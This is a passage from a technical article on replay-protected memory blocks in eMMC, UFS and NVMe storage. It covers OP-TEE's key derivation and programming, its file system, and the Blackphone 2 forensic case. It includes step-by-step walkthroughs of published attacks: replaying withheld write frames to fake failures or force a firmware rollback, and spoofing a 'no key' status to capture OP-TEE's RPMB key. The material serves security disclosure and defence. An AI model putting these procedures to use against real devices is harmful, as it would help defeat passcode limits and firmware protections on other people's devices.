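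Neither source measured data-centre drives specifically, and both are old. No public survey shows how many of today's data-centre drives have an RPMB, so a designer has to check each model. The standard Linux tool for NVMe drives has a command that lists a drive's RPMB targets and their sizes, or reports that the drive has none (Arch Linux's *NVME-RPMB(1)*).

RPMB is also optional in SD cards. The SD Association's *Boot, TCG and RPMB* (2022) explains that cards with an NVMe interface offer it through both that interface and the ordinary SD one.

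### The three standards compared

| | eMMC | UFS | NVMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Block writes and reads to the RPMB partition | Security Protocol Out and In | Security Send and Security Receive |
| Separate keys | One | One per region | One per target, up to seven targets |
| Data | 256 bytes per frame, up to 8 kilobytes per write on some chips | 256 bytes per frame; more than 4 kilobytes per command with Advanced RPMB | Multiples of 512 bytes, up to a limit that the drive reports |
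| Steps in a write, including its result | Three | Three, or one with Advanced RPMB | Three |
| Write counter | 32 bits, shared by data and configuration | 32 bits, one per region | 32 bits, one per target and one for the configuration block |
| MAC | HMAC-SHA-256 | HMAC-SHA-256 | HMAC-SHA-256, with room for other methods |
| Other settings under the key | Write protection | Write protection, on some devices | Boot-partition locks and permission to write-protect namespaces |

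### A shared key gives no proof to outsiders

In all three standards, the host and the storage device share one symmetric key, so the host can forge the device's read responses, and the device can forge the host's write commands.

NVM Express says the key is used to "sign" reads and writes, but a MAC is not a digital signature. A MAC has no equivalent of the public key, which lets anyone check a signature made with the matching private key but can't be used to make new ones.

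Suppose a company keeps a log on a server and stores the hash of the latest entry in an RPMB. An auditor wants to confirm that the company has not removed recent entries. She chooses a random nonce, the server forwards it to the drive, and the company gives her the reply. She can check the reply's MAC only if the company gives her the key, and even then she learns little because the server has the key too. The company could have taken last month's hash, added her nonce and computed the MAC on the server without contacting the drive. A valid reply shows only that somebody with the key produced it after she made her request.

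Separate keys in UFS and NVMe partly solve this problem. The auditor could program the key of one NVMe target herself before the company installed the drive, and keep that key secret. If she trusts the drive, a valid reply from that target would convince her, because only she and the drive could have computed its MAC. But the server could no longer update the hash on its own. She would have to compute the MAC for every write, in effect approving each new log entry or batch. She also couldn't use the drive's reply to convince a court or a second auditor, since she could have forged it.

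To convince outsiders in general, the system needs a digital signature from a component they trust. A TEE could hold the RPMB key, read the hash with a fresh nonce, and sign the result together with the auditor's own nonce. Anyone could check that signature, but they would have to trust the TEE to have read the block and reported the hash accurately, because they can't check the drive's MAC without the RPMB key.

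## How OP-TEE uses the block

OP-TEE is an open-source TEE for Arm processors with TrustZone. It runs alongside Linux, in the secure world, and hosts small programs called trusted applications, such as a firmware TPM. These programs need to keep keys and counters across restarts, and OP-TEE can store this data in an RPMB. The project publishes its code and design, so outsiders can see what a TEE has to do to use the block safely.

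Linux runs the hardware that controls the storage chip, and OP-TEE's *Secure storage* documentation states that OP-TEE has no eMMC driver. Every RPMB message therefore passes through Linux in the normal world, which an attacker may control.

### One secure write

Suppose a trusted application needs to save a new count of wrong PINs. It calls the write function of Trusted Storage, part of a programming interface for TEEs from the industry body GlobalPlatform, and specifies the RPMB as the destination. The file-system code in OP-TEE's core then encrypts the data in 256-byte blocks.

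The core then builds the frames. An older version of this code, copyrighted by STMicroelectronics (2014), shows each step. The code rejects a write that runs past the end of the RPMB or contains more frames than the chip can store in one access. It fills in the address and the write counter, then computes the MAC. OP-TEE read the counter from the chip at start-up and has since kept it in its own memory. The key stays in the secure world throughout.

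The frames have to cross into the normal world to reach the chip. OP-TEE copies them to memory that both worlds can read and write, and the processor switches to the normal world. The OP-TEE driver in the Linux kernel receives the request and, on the older of two routes, passes it to an ordinary Linux program called tee-supplicant. This program hands the frames back to the kernel, whose eMMC driver sends them to the chip. The reply returns by the same path to the shared memory.

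OP-TEE copies the last frame of the reply into its own memory before checking it, because hostile code in the normal world could otherwise change the frame after the check. It then checks the result code, the message type and the address. After a write, the counter must be one higher than before, and after a read, the nonce must match. Finally, OP-TEE recomputes the MAC and compares it with the one in the reply, using a routine whose running time does not depend on how many bytes match. The build option CFG_RPMB_FS_NO_MAC removes the MAC comparison, so a product built with it would accept forged replies.

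These checks let OP-TEE detect any change that the normal world makes to a frame, but the normal world can still delay or drop frames. For example, it can hold back a valid write and deliver it later, a weakness that Western Digital disclosed in 2020.

The normal world also returns a status code for each storage request, and no MAC covers that code. This led to a flaw in OP-TEE 4.5.0, described in NVD's *CVE-2025-46733 Detail*. GlobalPlatform requires the storage functions to stop a trusted application if they receive an unexpected code. OP-TEE passed codes from tee-supplicant to those functions unchecked, so an attacker who replaced tee-supplicant could crash the application (Debian, *CVE-2025-46733*). For some applications this meant only a loss of service, but the firmware TPM could disclose sensitive data, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-46733* (2025). The project has since fixed the flaw.

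### Why the Linux kernel took over from tee-supplicant

Linux can start ordinary programs such as tee-supplicant only late in boot, but some devices need the RPMB before then.

If a device encrypts its main file system and keeps the decryption key in a firmware TPM, Linux needs the TPM to unlock the file system. The TPM needs its saved state from the RPMB, but OP-TEE can reach the RPMB only through tee-supplicant, a program normally stored on the locked file system. *Linaro enables OP-TEE RPMB access directly from the Linux Kernel* (Apalodimas, 2024) describes the usual workaround. Developers put tee-supplicant in a small temporary file system that Linux loads into memory first, and make sure it starts before the TPM driver. Once Linux has unlocked the disk, they have to stop tee-supplicant and start it again from the real file system. Mistakes in this sequence can leave the device without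 a usable TPM. The same dependency affects the variables that control UEFI Secure Boot, the check on which operating systems a machine may start, because OP-TEE can store these variables in the RPMB too.

Linaro, the organisation that maintains OP-TEE, solved the problem by moving the relay into the kernel. Winkler had proposed a common Linux layer for RPMB devices in *rpmb* (2016), and Wiklander's patches (2024) connected OP-TEE to such a layer, the RPMB subsystem. The OP-TEE driver now passes frames straight to the kernel's eMMC code, so secure storage works as soon as the kernel has initialised its drivers. If the subsystem is missing, the driver falls back to tee-supplicant.

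The new route also helps OP-TEE find the right device. A board may have several devices with an RPMB, and Linux does not always detect them in the same order. OP-TEE can now check each device until it finds one that already holds the expected key.

Some systems use the RPMB before Linux starts. In a test of Wiklander's patches, the U-Boot bootloader was the first program to use the firmware TPM. Hauer (2025), in *tee*, added OP-TEE's RPMB requests to another bootloader, barebox. The bootloader and then the kernel may therefore relay frames during one start-up, but OP-TEE can apply the same checks in both cases. Moving the relay into the kernel makes storage available earlier but doesn't make the relay trustworthy, because the kernel, like tee-supplicant, belongs to the normal world.

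Other TEEs still depend on a helper program. Qualcomm's own TEE holds the RPMB key on many of the company's platforms. Harshal Dev's kernel patches from October 2026 describe how a Linux program forwards the TEE's RPMB packets to eMMC or UFS storage.

### Support for UFS and NVMe

OP-TEE's RPMB code was written for eMMC. In October 2025, Huo posted a patch series, *Add OP-TEE based RPMB driver for UFS devices*, to extend the kernel route to UFS, including all of a device's RPMB regions. Linux had the driver by July 2026, but OP-TEE's published code did not yet use it, as Wiklander noted in a mailing-list reply, *ufs* (2026).

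One obstacle is the identifier that OP-TEE uses to compute the authentication key. An eMMC chip supplies 16 bytes, while the UFS driver supplies a longer text of varying length. Jorge Ramirez-Ortiz, who was adding UFS support to OP-TEE, proposed that the kernel hash this text down to 16 bytes. Wiklander replied that the change would break any existing user of the interface. A different identifier gives a different key, and a storage device that already holds a key will not accept another.

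The UFS identifier combines the manufacturer, standard version, model, serial number, device version and date of manufacture. Huo added a comment to the code warning other developers not to change the format without understanding the effects. Even with the format unchanged, if a firmware update altered the device version, OP-TEE would compute a new key and lose access to its data.

Huo's driver also does not offer a UFS device to OP-TEE when Advanced RPMB is switched on. A phone maker that uses this driver therefore cannot use the faster one-command format.

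NVMe support is further behind. Winkler's 2016 proposal named NVMe alongside eMMC and UFS, but OP-TEE's documentation describes only eMMC, and Huo's patches add only UFS. Because NVMe has its own frame layout, a server designer who wants OP-TEE to hold a drive's key would have to change both OP-TEE's frame-building code and the Linux relay.

### Deriving the authentication key

OP-TEE does not need to store the authentication key, because it can recompute the key from two values that don't change. One is the processor's hardware unique key (HUK). The other is the eMMC chip's card identification register (CID), a 16-byte value that includes its serial number. Linaro's *derive_rpmb_key.py* (2023), a script for calculating the key outside the device, shows the formula:

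*K* = HMAC-SHA-256(HUK, *u* ‖ CID′)

The HUK, here 16 bytes long, is the HMAC key. The message begins with *u*, a four-byte number that identifies the purpose of the derived key and is zero for the RPMB. A compatibility mode for older systems omits *u*. CID′ is the identification register with two of its bytes set to zero. The output is 32 bytes, the size of an RPMB key.

The two cleared bytes hold the product revision and a checksum. According to a comment in the STMicroelectronics code, both can change when the eMMC chip's firmware is updated. The update doesn't change the authentication key inside the chip, so OP-TEE must still derive the same key afterwards. If it included those bytes when deriving the key, a routine update could permanently lock it out of the block.

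This derivation ties each key to one processor and one chip. If an attacker moves the eMMC chip to another device, the new processor has a different HUK and computes a different key, so the chip rejects its writes. An attacker who learns one chip's key cannot use it on another. If the attacker replaces the chip with one from a different phone, OP-TEE computes a key from the new chip's identifier and finds that the chip's replies do not match it.

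The processor, however, is not tied to one chip. OP-TEE computes a key for whichever chip it finds, so it would accept any chip that holds the key derived for it. If a repairer fits a new chip and programs it correctly, the old one remains valid. Someone could later put the old chip back with its old data, and the MACs, nonces and counter would all be correct. To prevent this, the processor would have to keep its own record of which chip is in use, for example in fuses.

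The identifier is not secret, so the key's security depends on the HUK. Some processor makers keep the method of reading the HUK confidential, so OP-TEE's code for some platforms uses a constant instead, according to OP-TEE's documentation. On such a platform, anyone who knows the constant and can read the chip's identifier can compute the RPMB key and forge writes. A company that adopts OP-TEE has to supply its own code for reading the real HUK.

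Keeping the HUK secret protects only the processor's copy of the key. *Exploiting RPMB authentication* found that on one phone the key could be extracted directly from the memory chip.

### Programming the key

A manufacturer can program the key only once, so a mistake in the build options can be permanent. Three options matter most:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| CFG_RPMB_FS | Includes RPMB storage in OP-TEE |
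| CFG_RPMB_TESTKEY | Uses a fixed key from the source code instead of deriving one |
| CFG_RPMB_WRITE_KEY | Lets OP-TEE program the key into a chip that has none |

The test key is the same on every device and appears in OP-TEE's public source code. Developers can use it without reading the HUK, and Linaro's script prints a warning whenever someone requests it. If a company sold a board with this key in its chip, anyone who could send commands to the chip could forge writes, and no software update could fix that.

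When CFG_RPMB_WRITE_KEY is enabled, OP-TEE sends the derived key unencrypted to the normal world, which passes it to the chip. OP-TEE's documentation restricts this option to testing and development because the normal world can request the key at any restart.

Suppose an attacker controls Linux on a finished product whose chip already has its key. When OP-TEE starts and asks for the chip's details, he gives the real identifier. When OP-TEE tries to read the write counter, he withholds the request from the chip and returns 0x0007, the code for a chip with no key. OP-TEE accepts this answer without a MAC, because a chip without a key could not compute one. OP-TEE then derives the real key and sends it out to be programmed, and the attacker records it. With the key, he can write to the chip and forge its replies.

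Automatic key programming also weakens the pairing. An attacker can install a blank chip, let OP-TEE program it, and later put the original back. On a board with several RPMBs, OP-TEE can also program the wrong device by accident, although tee-supplicant has an option to specify the intended chip by its identifier.

A manufacturer might use an OP-TEE build with automatic programming in the factory and install a different build on the products it sells. The documentation warns that this is not fully secure either. An attacker who recovers the factory build from one device can install it on others of the same model and extract their keys.

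The documentation recommends programming the key from the normal world during production, in a secure environment. The factory reads the chip's identifier, computes the key with Linaro's script and writes it with a standard Linux tool. But the script needs the HUK, from which OP-TEE also derives its other secrets.

Stauffer (2025) described this difficulty on the OP-TEE mailing list. He was working with NXP's i.MX8M processor, whose HUK is hard to extract and changes when the manufacturer closes the device by setting it to start only signed software. If OP-TEE derived and programmed the key before this step, it would compute a different key afterwards and lose access to the block. OP-TEE therefore has a function, plat_rpmb_key_is_ready, that each platform can use to prevent access until the HUK is final.

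Stauffer had written a small addition that releases only the finished RPMB key, and only in a build marked as insecure. A factory could use this build to read the key, program the chip and perhaps save the key in a production database. The HUK stays inside the processor, and the key is certain to match the one OP-TEE will use. Jerome Forissier replied and encouraged him to submit the code. He said automatic programming had been a quick solution for development and that the newer kernel route deliberately leaves out key writing. Stauffer's method exposes fewer secrets than extracting the HUK, but a factory that keeps the keys must protect the database for as long as the products are in use.

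### The file system inside the block

OP-TEE divides the RPMB into three areas. The first 128 bytes hold a description of the partition, including a format version. A file table starts at byte 512 and grows upward as applications add files, while the files' contents start at the other end of the block and grow downward.

Each entry in the table is 256 bytes, the size of one RPMB data unit. It contains 16 bytes of numbers, including the file's location and size, followed by a 16-byte encrypted key and up to 224 bytes for the file name. Because an entry fits in one frame, the chip either replaces all of it or leaves it unchanged.

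OP-TEE protects files from power cuts. If a change is small enough for the chip to write in one access, OP-TEE can overwrite the old data directly. Otherwise, it writes a new copy in free space and then, as the last step, updates the file's table entry to point to it. If the power fails before that step, the entry still points to the old data, which is complete. The application therefore sees either the complete old version or the complete new one.

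Anyone can read an RPMB, so OP-TEE encrypts the files. It derives a storage key for the device from the HUK and a processor identifier, then derives a key for each trusted application from that storage key. Each file has its own random key, which OP-TEE encrypts with the application's key and stores in the file's table entry. One application's key cannot decrypt another's files. OP-TEE does not encrypt the file table itself, so anyone who reads the block can see the file names and sizes.

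OP-TEE encrypts files in the RPMB with AES in CBC mode, which hides their contents but does not detect changes. This is acceptable because the frame's MAC detects changes on the way to and from the chip. For files on an ordinary disk, OP-TEE uses AES-GCM, which both encrypts and authenticates the data.

### Keeping the files elsewhere and a root hash in the block

By default, OP-TEE stores its files in the ordinary Linux file system, usually in /data/tee, where they can be much larger than in the RPMB. OP-TEE encrypts each file and protects it with a hash tree, in which every node authenticates its two child nodes and a block of data. The top node therefore authenticates the whole file, and OP-TEE can check one block without reading all the others. A separate directory file lists everything in storage.

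The hash trees expose altered data but not a rollback, since an old copy of all of /data/tee still matches its own hash trees. If a developer turns on both kinds of storage, OP-TEE detects rollbacks with a small file in the RPMB called dirfile.db.hash. It contains a single root hash that represents the state of all the files on the disk. When an application changes a file, the root hash changes, and OP-TEE has to update its copy in the RPMB. If an attacker restores an old copy of the files, their root hash no longer matches the one in the RPMB, which the attacker cannot change without the authentication key.

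With this method, a few dozen bytes in the RPMB can protect any amount of data on the disk. Each recorded change requires an authenticated write. If an attacker deletes the files, OP-TEE can tell from the root hash that they are missing, but it has no copy to restore.

Applications have to choose where to store their data. They can ask for RPMB storage or ordinary storage by name, or leave the choice to OP-TEE, which then prefers the ordinary file system if the build includes it. The build options therefore determine both where the data go and how well OP-TEE can detect a rollback:

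| Storage in the build | Default location of files | Reported rollback protection |
|---|---|---|
| Linux file system only | Linux file system | 0 |
| RPMB only | RPMB | 1000 |
| Both | Linux file system, with a root hash in the RPMB | 1000 |

The numbers in the last column follow GlobalPlatform's scale. Level 100 means rollback protection relies on the normal world, and level 1000 means it relies on hardware the TEE controls. OP-TEE uses 0 for no protection. GlobalPlatform requires a minimum level of protection, which the default build, with ordinary files and no RPMB, does not meet.

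Readers can overestimate the protection that level 1000 indicates. The TEE controls the RPMB's key but still relies on the normal world to reach the chip. According to the documentation, the level depends only on whether the build includes RPMB storage, so a device with the public test key would also report 1000. An auditor who wants to rely on this number also needs to know how the manufacturer programmed the key.

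Arm's Trusted Services project provides common services for secure-world software. Its *Secure Storage Service* places RPMB storage in the "protected" class, for external memory that needs encryption and replay protection, as distinct from "internal trusted" storage, such as flash on the processor die or in its package. It also lists an external alternative to the RPMB, a separate serial flash chip that only the secure world can access. That would remove the dependence on the untrusted normal world as a relay, but it requires an additional chip on the board and a driver in the secure world.

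### NVIDIA's Jetson modules

Vendors can change the standard design, as NVIDIA does on its Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and other devices that run AI models. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Storage*, Jetson Linux uses OP-TEE and stores its secure files in the Linux file system by default. NVIDIA supports RPMB storage on the Jetson AGX Orin series but not on the smaller Orin NX and Orin Nano, so closely related products can differ in whether they detect a rollback.

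NVIDIA also replaces OP-TEE's key formula with its own:

RPMB key = AES-CBC(source, OEM_K1, ECID)

The source is a 32-byte constant printed in NVIDIA's documentation. OEM_K1 is a secret that the product's manufacturer burns into the processor's fuses. ECID is the processor's identification number, used as the initial value for the encryption. OP-TEE generates the key only if the manufacturer has also burned a fuse bit that marks its own keys as valid.

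The manufacturer has to put the same key into the eMMC chip, either with its own tool or by adding the key to the configuration file that Jetson Linux uses for burning fuses. OP-TEE then recomputes the key whenever it needs to build RPMB frames.

NVIDIA's formula doesn't include anything that identifies the eMMC chip, so each processor has a single RPMB key. A replacement chip must receive the same key, and both chips would then accept commands made for either. OP-TEE's standard formula would give them different keys. The constant in NVIDIA's formula is public and the ECID is an identifier, so the key's security depends on OEM_K1 staying secret. If a manufacturer burned the same OEM_K1 into a whole product line, anyone who learned it could compute the RPMB key of every unit whose ECID they could read. A manufacturer can avoid this by choosing a different OEM_K1 for each unit.

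### Testing without a physical chip

Developers who experiment on real chips can ruin them, because each chip accepts only one key. For this reason, tee-supplicant has long been able to emulate an RPMB. The commit that added this feature, *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) support*, made emulation the default so that developers could test OP-TEE on systems that lacked an eMMC chip or kernel support for RPMB. The emulated RPMB has no key after each restart, so developers have to use it with automatic key programming. Because the emulation runs inside tee-supplicant, they cannot use it to test a route that bypasses that program.

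Kiszka's 2025 addition to QEMU imitates the eMMC chip instead. Frames have to pass through the emulated machine's bootloader or kernel to reach it, as they would on a real board. His announcement, reproduced in a reply by Sumit (2025), describes a complete test system that combined Arm's low-level firmware and OP-TEE with two trusted applications: a firmware TPM and a store for UEFI variables. U-Boot and Linux used both applications, and the test included Secure Boot and disk encryption. Emulation was slow, and encrypting the disk at first start took 20 minutes.

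Developers can use the emulated RPMB to check that key programming, MACs and the write counter work together. The emulated RPMB keeps no state across restarts, so they still need a real chip to test whether a device detects an old disk image after a full shutdown.

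## The protocol weakness Western Digital disclosed in 2020

Rotem Sela and Brian Mastenbrook of Western Digital found that anyone relaying RPMB messages between the host and the chip can make the host's record of its writes differ from the chip's. The attacker can do this without the key, by delaying, dropping and repeating frames. Western Digital announced the finding on 10 November 2020, after sharing the details with several processor and software makers. The company attributed the fault to the protocol, which "fails to ensure freshness of write requests and responses".

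A write request stays valid until the chip's counter moves past the count inside it, however long that takes. The reply has no nonce, so the host can match it to a request only by the address, result and counter it contains.

To exploit these gaps, an attacker must be able to intercept traffic between the processor and the chip, which is possible in many devices. CERT/CC describes an attacker with physical access to the device. Western Digital also mentions designs in which an untrusted operating system performs the RPMB operations for a TEE, as Linux does for OP-TEE. An attacker who controls that operating system can withhold frames without opening the case.

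### A successful write that looks like a failure

Take again the phone that keeps its count of wrong passcodes in half sector 16. The stored count is 3 and the write counter is 42. Under JEDEC's rules for replies, an attacker could proceed like this:

1. He sends the chip a write frame for half sector 16 with random bytes in place of the MAC. The chip refuses it. He requests the result and saves the reply, which contains address 16, counter 42, the error code 0x0002 and a valid MAC.
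2. The user enters a fourth wrong passcode. The phone sends a write frame with count 42 and the new value, 4.
3. The attacker delivers this frame. The chip stores the 4 and raises its counter to 43.
4. The phone requests the result. The attacker discards the chip's success reply and returns the refusal he saved.

The refusal passes every check the phone can make. The chip computed the refusal's MAC, the address is right, and 42 is the expected counter value after a failed write. A nonce would have exposed the refusal, because the phone would have generated a new one for this write, but the nonce field contains only zeros.

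The phone now works with a count of 42 and a stored value of 3, while the chip has 43 and 4. If the phone repeats the write with count 42, the chip rejects it with 0x0003. Software that cannot recover from this may stop using its storage, and at least one vendor confirmed to CERT/CC that the weakness can cause a denial of service.

The consequences can be worse for a file system. The Android Open Source Project (2015) describes them in the comments of its RPMB code for Trusty, Google's TEE for Android devices. Trusty completes each change by writing a superblock, a block it uses to determine which other blocks are in use. If it receives a false failure for that write, it treats the change as cancelled and the new blocks as free. On the chip, however, the change has taken effect and those blocks contain live data. Trusty's next write could then overwrite one of them.

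### One write delivered in place of another

The second outcome CERT/CC names is more useful to an attacker who wants to bring back old software. Suppose a device uses half sector 20 to store the lowest firmware version it will accept. The stored value is 6 and the write counter is 50.

1. The device installs version 7 and sends a write frame with count 50 and the value 7. The attacker keeps the frame and returns a saved refusal, or nothing at all.
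2. The device treats the write as failed, which is correct for now. The chip still has the value 6 and counter 50.
3. The device installs version 8, which fixes a security hole in version 7. It sends a write frame for the same half sector, again with count 50, and the value 8.
4. The attacker discards the new frame and delivers the one he kept. Its MAC and count are both correct, so the chip stores 7 and raises its counter to 51.
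5. The device requests the result, and the attacker passes on the chip's reply unchanged. It reports success at half sector 20, with counter 51.

The evidence available to the device indicates that the chip now holds 8. At the next start, the attacker supplies the vulnerable version 7, and the device accepts it.

The attack works only because the first frame was still valid when the attacker delivered it and the chip's reply contained neither the data nor a nonce tying the reply to that frame. CERT/CC describes the stored content as "unmodified by the attacker" because the host composed it.

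The attacker must keep the counter at 50 between the two frames. A successful write to any address would raise it and invalidate his saved frame, so he must block every write in the meantime. This may be conspicuous if the two updates are weeks apart. It is much easier when the host retries within seconds with changed data, such as a failure count that has risen after another wrong passcode.

A restart can also help the attacker. If the power fails after the host sends a write and before it receives the reply, the restarted host cannot determine whether somebody still has a valid frame for the current count. If it then reads its data first and the counter second, the attacker can deliver the saved frame between the two reads. The host then holds the old data alongside the new counter value, so its next write succeeds and it gets no sign that anything has changed. Trusty reads the counter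 first, so a frame delivered after that read makes the host's count out of date, and its next write fails with a counter error.

The same methods work against write protection. Western Digital warns that hosts relying on the Secure Write Protect Configuration may fail to open or close a protected region when they intend to. An attacker could, for example, keep a command that unlocks a region and deliver it in place of a later command that locks it. The host would then treat the region as locked even though any program could change it.

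### The limits of the attack

The MAC stops the attacker from inventing content, so he cannot turn the 7 into a 5 or send it to another half sector. He also cannot lower the counter, and the chip accepts only one frame for each count. At any moment, he can choose only among the frames the host has made for the current count. There is usually one, or a few more if the host has retried after failures.

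The chip's contents therefore never go back to an earlier state, although the attacker can make the chip skip an update. The host made the frame with count 50 after the chip had accepted all the writes before it, so even a frame held for a year is newer than anything on the chip. This assumes that the host checks the MAC and nonce when it reads the counter, since a forged counter value would let the attacker collect frames for future counts.

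According to *Exploiting RPMB authentication*, an unauthorized user cannot change the stored data. This is true of the data's contents, but Sela and Mastenbrook found that such a user may still control whether and when the chip stores what the host has written. If the data is a wrong-passcode count or a minimum firmware version, a missing update can be enough to defeat the protection. A related attack on laptop boot flash suppresses counter increments.

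### How the host can protect itself

The easiest check is whether the counter in a success reply is exactly one higher than the counter in the request. This detects old success replies but not the firmware attack, in which the reply with counter 51 is new but refers to the wrong frame.

After a failure reply, the host should read the counter with a new nonce. In the passcode example, the phone would read 43, which would show that the chip had accepted a write despite the reported failure. If the counter were still 42, the write would not have taken effect yet, but the attacker might still have the frame.

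The host can check what the chip stored by reading the data back with a new nonce and comparing it with what it sent. In the firmware example, the device would receive 7 instead of 8. The result also stays valid for longer than the result of an ordinary read. With the counter at 51, every frame made for 50 is no longer valid and no frame for 51 exists yet, so nobody can change the contents until the host produces another write.

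The host can also invalidate a held frame by writing dummy data to a sector it does not use. Suppose the attacker has a frame with count 50 when the device restarts. The host reads the counter with a nonce, gets 50, and sends the dummy write with that count. If the chip accepts the write, its counter moves to 51 and it will reject the held frame.

The attacker might deliver his held frame instead of the dummy. The counter then also moves to 51, but the chip's reply contains the held frame's address, so a host that compares addresses will detect the swap. A host that doesn't compare them is still safe if it reads its data only after the dummy write. By then the chip has accepted one of the two frames and both have expired, so the host reads a state that the attacker can no longer alter. If he blocks both frames, he cannot produce a success reply with counter 51, and the host should refuse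 to continue.

TamaGo's RPMB package, which the log-checking device ArmoredWitness uses for storage, implements two of these measures and cites Western Digital's white paper for them. A program calls the package's Init function before using the block and passes the number of an unused sector as the dummyBlock argument, which the package needs "to invalidate uncommitted writes". The Write function performs the counter check.

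The package's documentation mentions the dummy write only for initialisation. If a later write fails, the program should initialise the block again before writing anything else, because its next frame would otherwise have the same count as the one that failed. The extra dummy write uses only one step of the counter.

Trusty doesn't need an unused sector because it checks a real write. After every start and every failed write, it reads back the data of the next successful write and compares it with what it sent. One comparison is enough because that write invalidates all earlier frames. This holds only if Trusty sends one write at a time. If it sent several without waiting for replies, an attacker could collect frames for several successive write-counter values, and Trusty would have to check that many writes after a restart.

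If the comparison fails, Trusty blocks all further reads and writes until it restarts or reopens the file system, then rebuilds its file system state from the data on the chip. If a superblock write fails, Trusty immediately writes a new superblock without the cancelled change. The new superblock replaces anything the attacker may have delivered and invalidates any frame the attacker still holds.

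According to the comments, Trusty may still report a failure to an application for a change that the chip later accepts. An application that uses the TEE to record a payment, for instance, should check whether the record exists before it creates another.

Trusty also has to handle accidental faults. According to comments in its code, reading the counter occasionally returns an incorrect response, so the code tries several times. If every attempt fails, it sets its own count to the value at which the counter expires, and all later writes fail. An unreliable connection can therefore cause the same loss of service as an attack. That risk is reasonable for a key store, but perhaps not for a device that has to keep running unattended.

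### Vendors and severity scores

CERT/CC lists products from Google, Intel and MediaTek as affected. Western Digital's advisory adds Samsung and Nvidia. Each flaw has a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws, and most have a severity score between 0 and 10.

| Vendor | CVE number | Products | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek, and the protocol in general | CVE-2020-13799 | All versions of eMMC, UFS and NVMe | 6.8 |
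| Google | CVE-2020-0436 | Not specified by CERT/CC | Not given by CERT/CC |
| Intel | CVE-2020-12355 | Trusted Execution Engine before version 4.0.30 | 5.3 |
| Samsung | CVE-2020-35551 | Mobile devices with Exynos processors and Android 8 to 10 | 9.8 |
| Nvidia | CVE-2021-1067 | SHIELD TV before version 8.2.2 | 6.8 |

SecurityWeek's *Western Digital Finds Replay Attack Protection Flaw Affecting Multiple Vendors* reported at the time that Google and MediaTek did not appear to have issued advisories. The Nvidia flaw is an example of the write-protection problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-1067* (2021) describes how an attacker could write to the block that holds the write-protect configuration, and so might gain privileges or disable the device.

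The score of 6.8 is for an attacker who has physical access to the device, needs no account on it and can carry out the attack easily. Samsung's score is much higher only because it is for an attacker who works over a network. Intruder's *CVE-2020-35551* gives the full rating, which otherwise matches that of CVE-2020-13799.

Neither rating fits a phone very well. An attacker who controls the phone's operating system can hold back frames remotely, so he doesn't always need physical access. But he has to gain that control first, and the network rating is for attacks that need no privileges. Intel's *2020.2 IPU* (2020) assumes physical access for its own flaw and rates the effect on integrity as high and on confidentiality as none. The confidentiality rating seems right for the protocol as a whole, since anyone can read an RPMB without attacking it.

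The catalogue entry for the protocol flaw can also mislead a buyer about which chips have it. *CVE-2020-13799* (2020) reproduces the entry's history. The entry first described a flaw in Western Digital's own iNAND chips. In December 2020 a new description attributed the flaw to the protocol, but the list of affected products still named three iNAND models. CERT/CC, by contrast, lists Western Digital as not affected. Any chip that follows the standard correctly will accept a held write, so changing to another brand would not help.

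### The standards since 2020

In its advisory, Western Digital asks vendors of host systems to provide updates and says they can add protections to their initialisation and error-handling routines. It offers no firmware update for storage chips. NIST's *CVE-2020-13799 Detail* (2020) describes the flaw as present in all versions of the three storage standards.

JEDEC's 2025 edition of the eMMC standard still has no nonce in writes or their replies. The 2024 NVMe specification keeps the three-step write. Advanced RPMB in UFS needs only one command for a write, but an attacker with access to the wires can still withhold that command and deliver it later.

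A nonce in the write command would remove most of the ambiguity. If the host put a new nonce in each write, and the chip copied it into the reply and included it in the MAC, the replies to the writes of 7 and 8 in the firmware example would differ. A saved refusal would also contain the wrong nonce. The chip would still accept a held frame, because it cannot check how long ago the host made it, but the host would detect the substitution as soon as it received the reply.

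The host-side measures work with chips already in use, but a buyer can't tell from the chip's specification whether a device applies them. Public databases may not settle the matter either. In June 2021, OP-TEE versions up to 3.11.0 were added to the catalogue entry as affected products, which suggests that a later version has a fix. However, *Replay Attack Affecting op-tee/optee_os package* (Snyk, 2022) lists every version as affected and none as fixed. A company that builds on OP-TEE can test its own device by holding back a write, restarting the device, delivering the held frame in place of the next write, and checking whether the software detects the substitution.

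## The Blackphone 2 and the key stored in plain text

Western Digital's attack works without the authentication key, so the attacker can only choose among frames that the host has already made. An attacker with the key can write anything. In *Exploiting RPMB authentication in a closed source TEE implementation*, Fukami, Buurke and Geradts (2024) extracted the key from a phone's storage chip and used it to recover data that the phone had wiped.

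The researchers, who worked at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, accidentally triggered a Blackphone 2's data wipe while developing a way to guess its password. The phone, released in 2015 for people concerned about privacy, had a Qualcomm processor and ran a modified version of Android. The laboratory restored the flash from a backup, much as Skorobogatov had done with the iPhone 5c, but the phone still could not decrypt its data. The wipe had changed a number in the RPMB, and nobody could change it back without the key.

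### How the phone tied its disk key to a counter

The Blackphone encrypts the user's data with a disk key. Qualcomm's TEE keeps this key in an encrypted file called the keystore, together with the number of wrong passwords entered so far. The keystore is in the main flash, where anyone who can access the chip can copy it and write it back. But the keystore's encryption depends on a secret fixed in the processor, so an attacker cannot read or edit it.

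The phone stores an anti-rollback counter in the RPMB to detect an old keystore. This counter is ordinary data, separate from the write counter that the storage chip maintains. For each keystore entry, the TEE computes a MAC over the encrypted entry and the anti-rollback counter together. When the user enters a password, the TEE reads the anti-rollback counter from the RPMB and recomputes the MAC. It decrypts the entry and loads the disk key into the processor's encryption hardware only if the MAC matches.

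After thirty wrong passwords, the TEE deletes the disk key from the keystore, adds one to the anti-rollback counter and writes both back. Suppose this raises the counter from 16 to 17. An attacker who restores the old keystore also restores a MAC for 16. The TEE computes the MAC for 17, finds a mismatch and rejects the entry, even though the old keystore contains the right disk key and the processor still has the secret that decrypts it.

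The design is better at stopping an attacker from undoing a wipe than at limiting password guesses. In the researchers' experiment, thirty wrong passwords raised the anti-rollback counter by only one. The keystore holds the tally of wrong passwords, so an attacker who restored the flash before the thirtieth guess would bring back a lower tally with a MAC that still matched. Fukami and colleagues agree that Skorobogatov's attack would in theory work on this phone before the wipe. The phone could have prevented this by raising the counter after every wrong password, which would require one authenticated write each time.

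### The wipe and the restore

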